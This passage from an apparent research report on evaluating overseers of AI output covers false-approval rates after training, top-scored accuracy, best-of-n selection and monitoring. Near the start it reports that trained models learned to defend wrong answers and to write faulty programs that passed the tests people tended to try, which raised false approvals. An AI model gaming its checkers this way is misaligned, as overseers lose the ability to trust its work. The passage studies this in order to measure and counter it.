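| Story questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers than before training. The figures cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. People also didn't try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers more consistently and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try.

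An experimenter who tested these people only on outputs from before training would have reported a false-approval rate of 41 percent, but the rate on the trained model's outputs was 65 percent. The experimenter therefore has to draw new outputs from the trained model, have experts grade them, and test the overseer again, ideally at several points during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. At least some of the experts should also grade without the overseer's rubric, because grading new outputs with the same rubric can't reveal what it omits.

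### What to measure at the top

Accuracy among the top-scored outputs is the simplest measure. The experimenter takes the 10 percent of outputs that the overseer scores highest and reports how many of them experts consider good enough to use. With 500 outputs, that is only 50, and if experts reject five of them, the 95 percent interval for the share of bad outputs runs from about 4 to 21 percent. It therefore makes sense for experts to review more of the top-scored outputs than a random sample would include. Correlation is a poor measure here because it falls when the outputs are about equally good.

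If the overseer's scores will be used to select outputs, the experimenter should also report how the true quality of the selected output changes as n, the number of candidates, grows. Experts grade a pool of, say, 100 outputs for each request. The experimenter repeatedly draws 4, 16 or 64 of them, takes the one the overseer scores highest, and averages the experts' grades for these picks. If the average levels off or falls at a smaller n than the formula predicts, this suggests that the overseer makes large errors on the outputs it scores highest.

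Comparing the picks with the best output in the pool is harder, because the experts may have graded their highest-scoring output too generously. If the experts' grades have a reliability of 0.5, an overseer that captures 70 percent of the possible gain will appear to capture only 50 percent. The average grade of the picks doesn't have this problem as long as the experts' errors are independent of the overseer's.

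When the scores will train a model, the most important figure is the rate of false approvals after optimization, reported alongside the rate before it. Like the agent score difference, it measures whether the overseer rewards bad work, but it uses outputs that training produced. Best-of-n selection takes less compute, but it can't replace this measurement, because a trained model may often write outputs that the original model would almost never write.

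### When average accuracy still matters

In monitoring, the overseer scores all the work, and nobody selects or trains on the high scores. A hospital that wants to know what share of last month's reports had critical defects needs an overseer that is accurate across the whole range of scores. Consistent leniency or strictness doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it would distort this estimate. The hospital needs the same accuracy to compare two AI systems by their average scores, and Landesberg accepts overall agreement as a suitable measure for that purpose.

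If the hospital uses low scores to decide which reports an expert should recheck, accuracy at the bottom matters most, so G would be the better overseer. If the expert could recheck only one of the ten reports, the hospital would send the worst one using G's scores and the third worst using F's.
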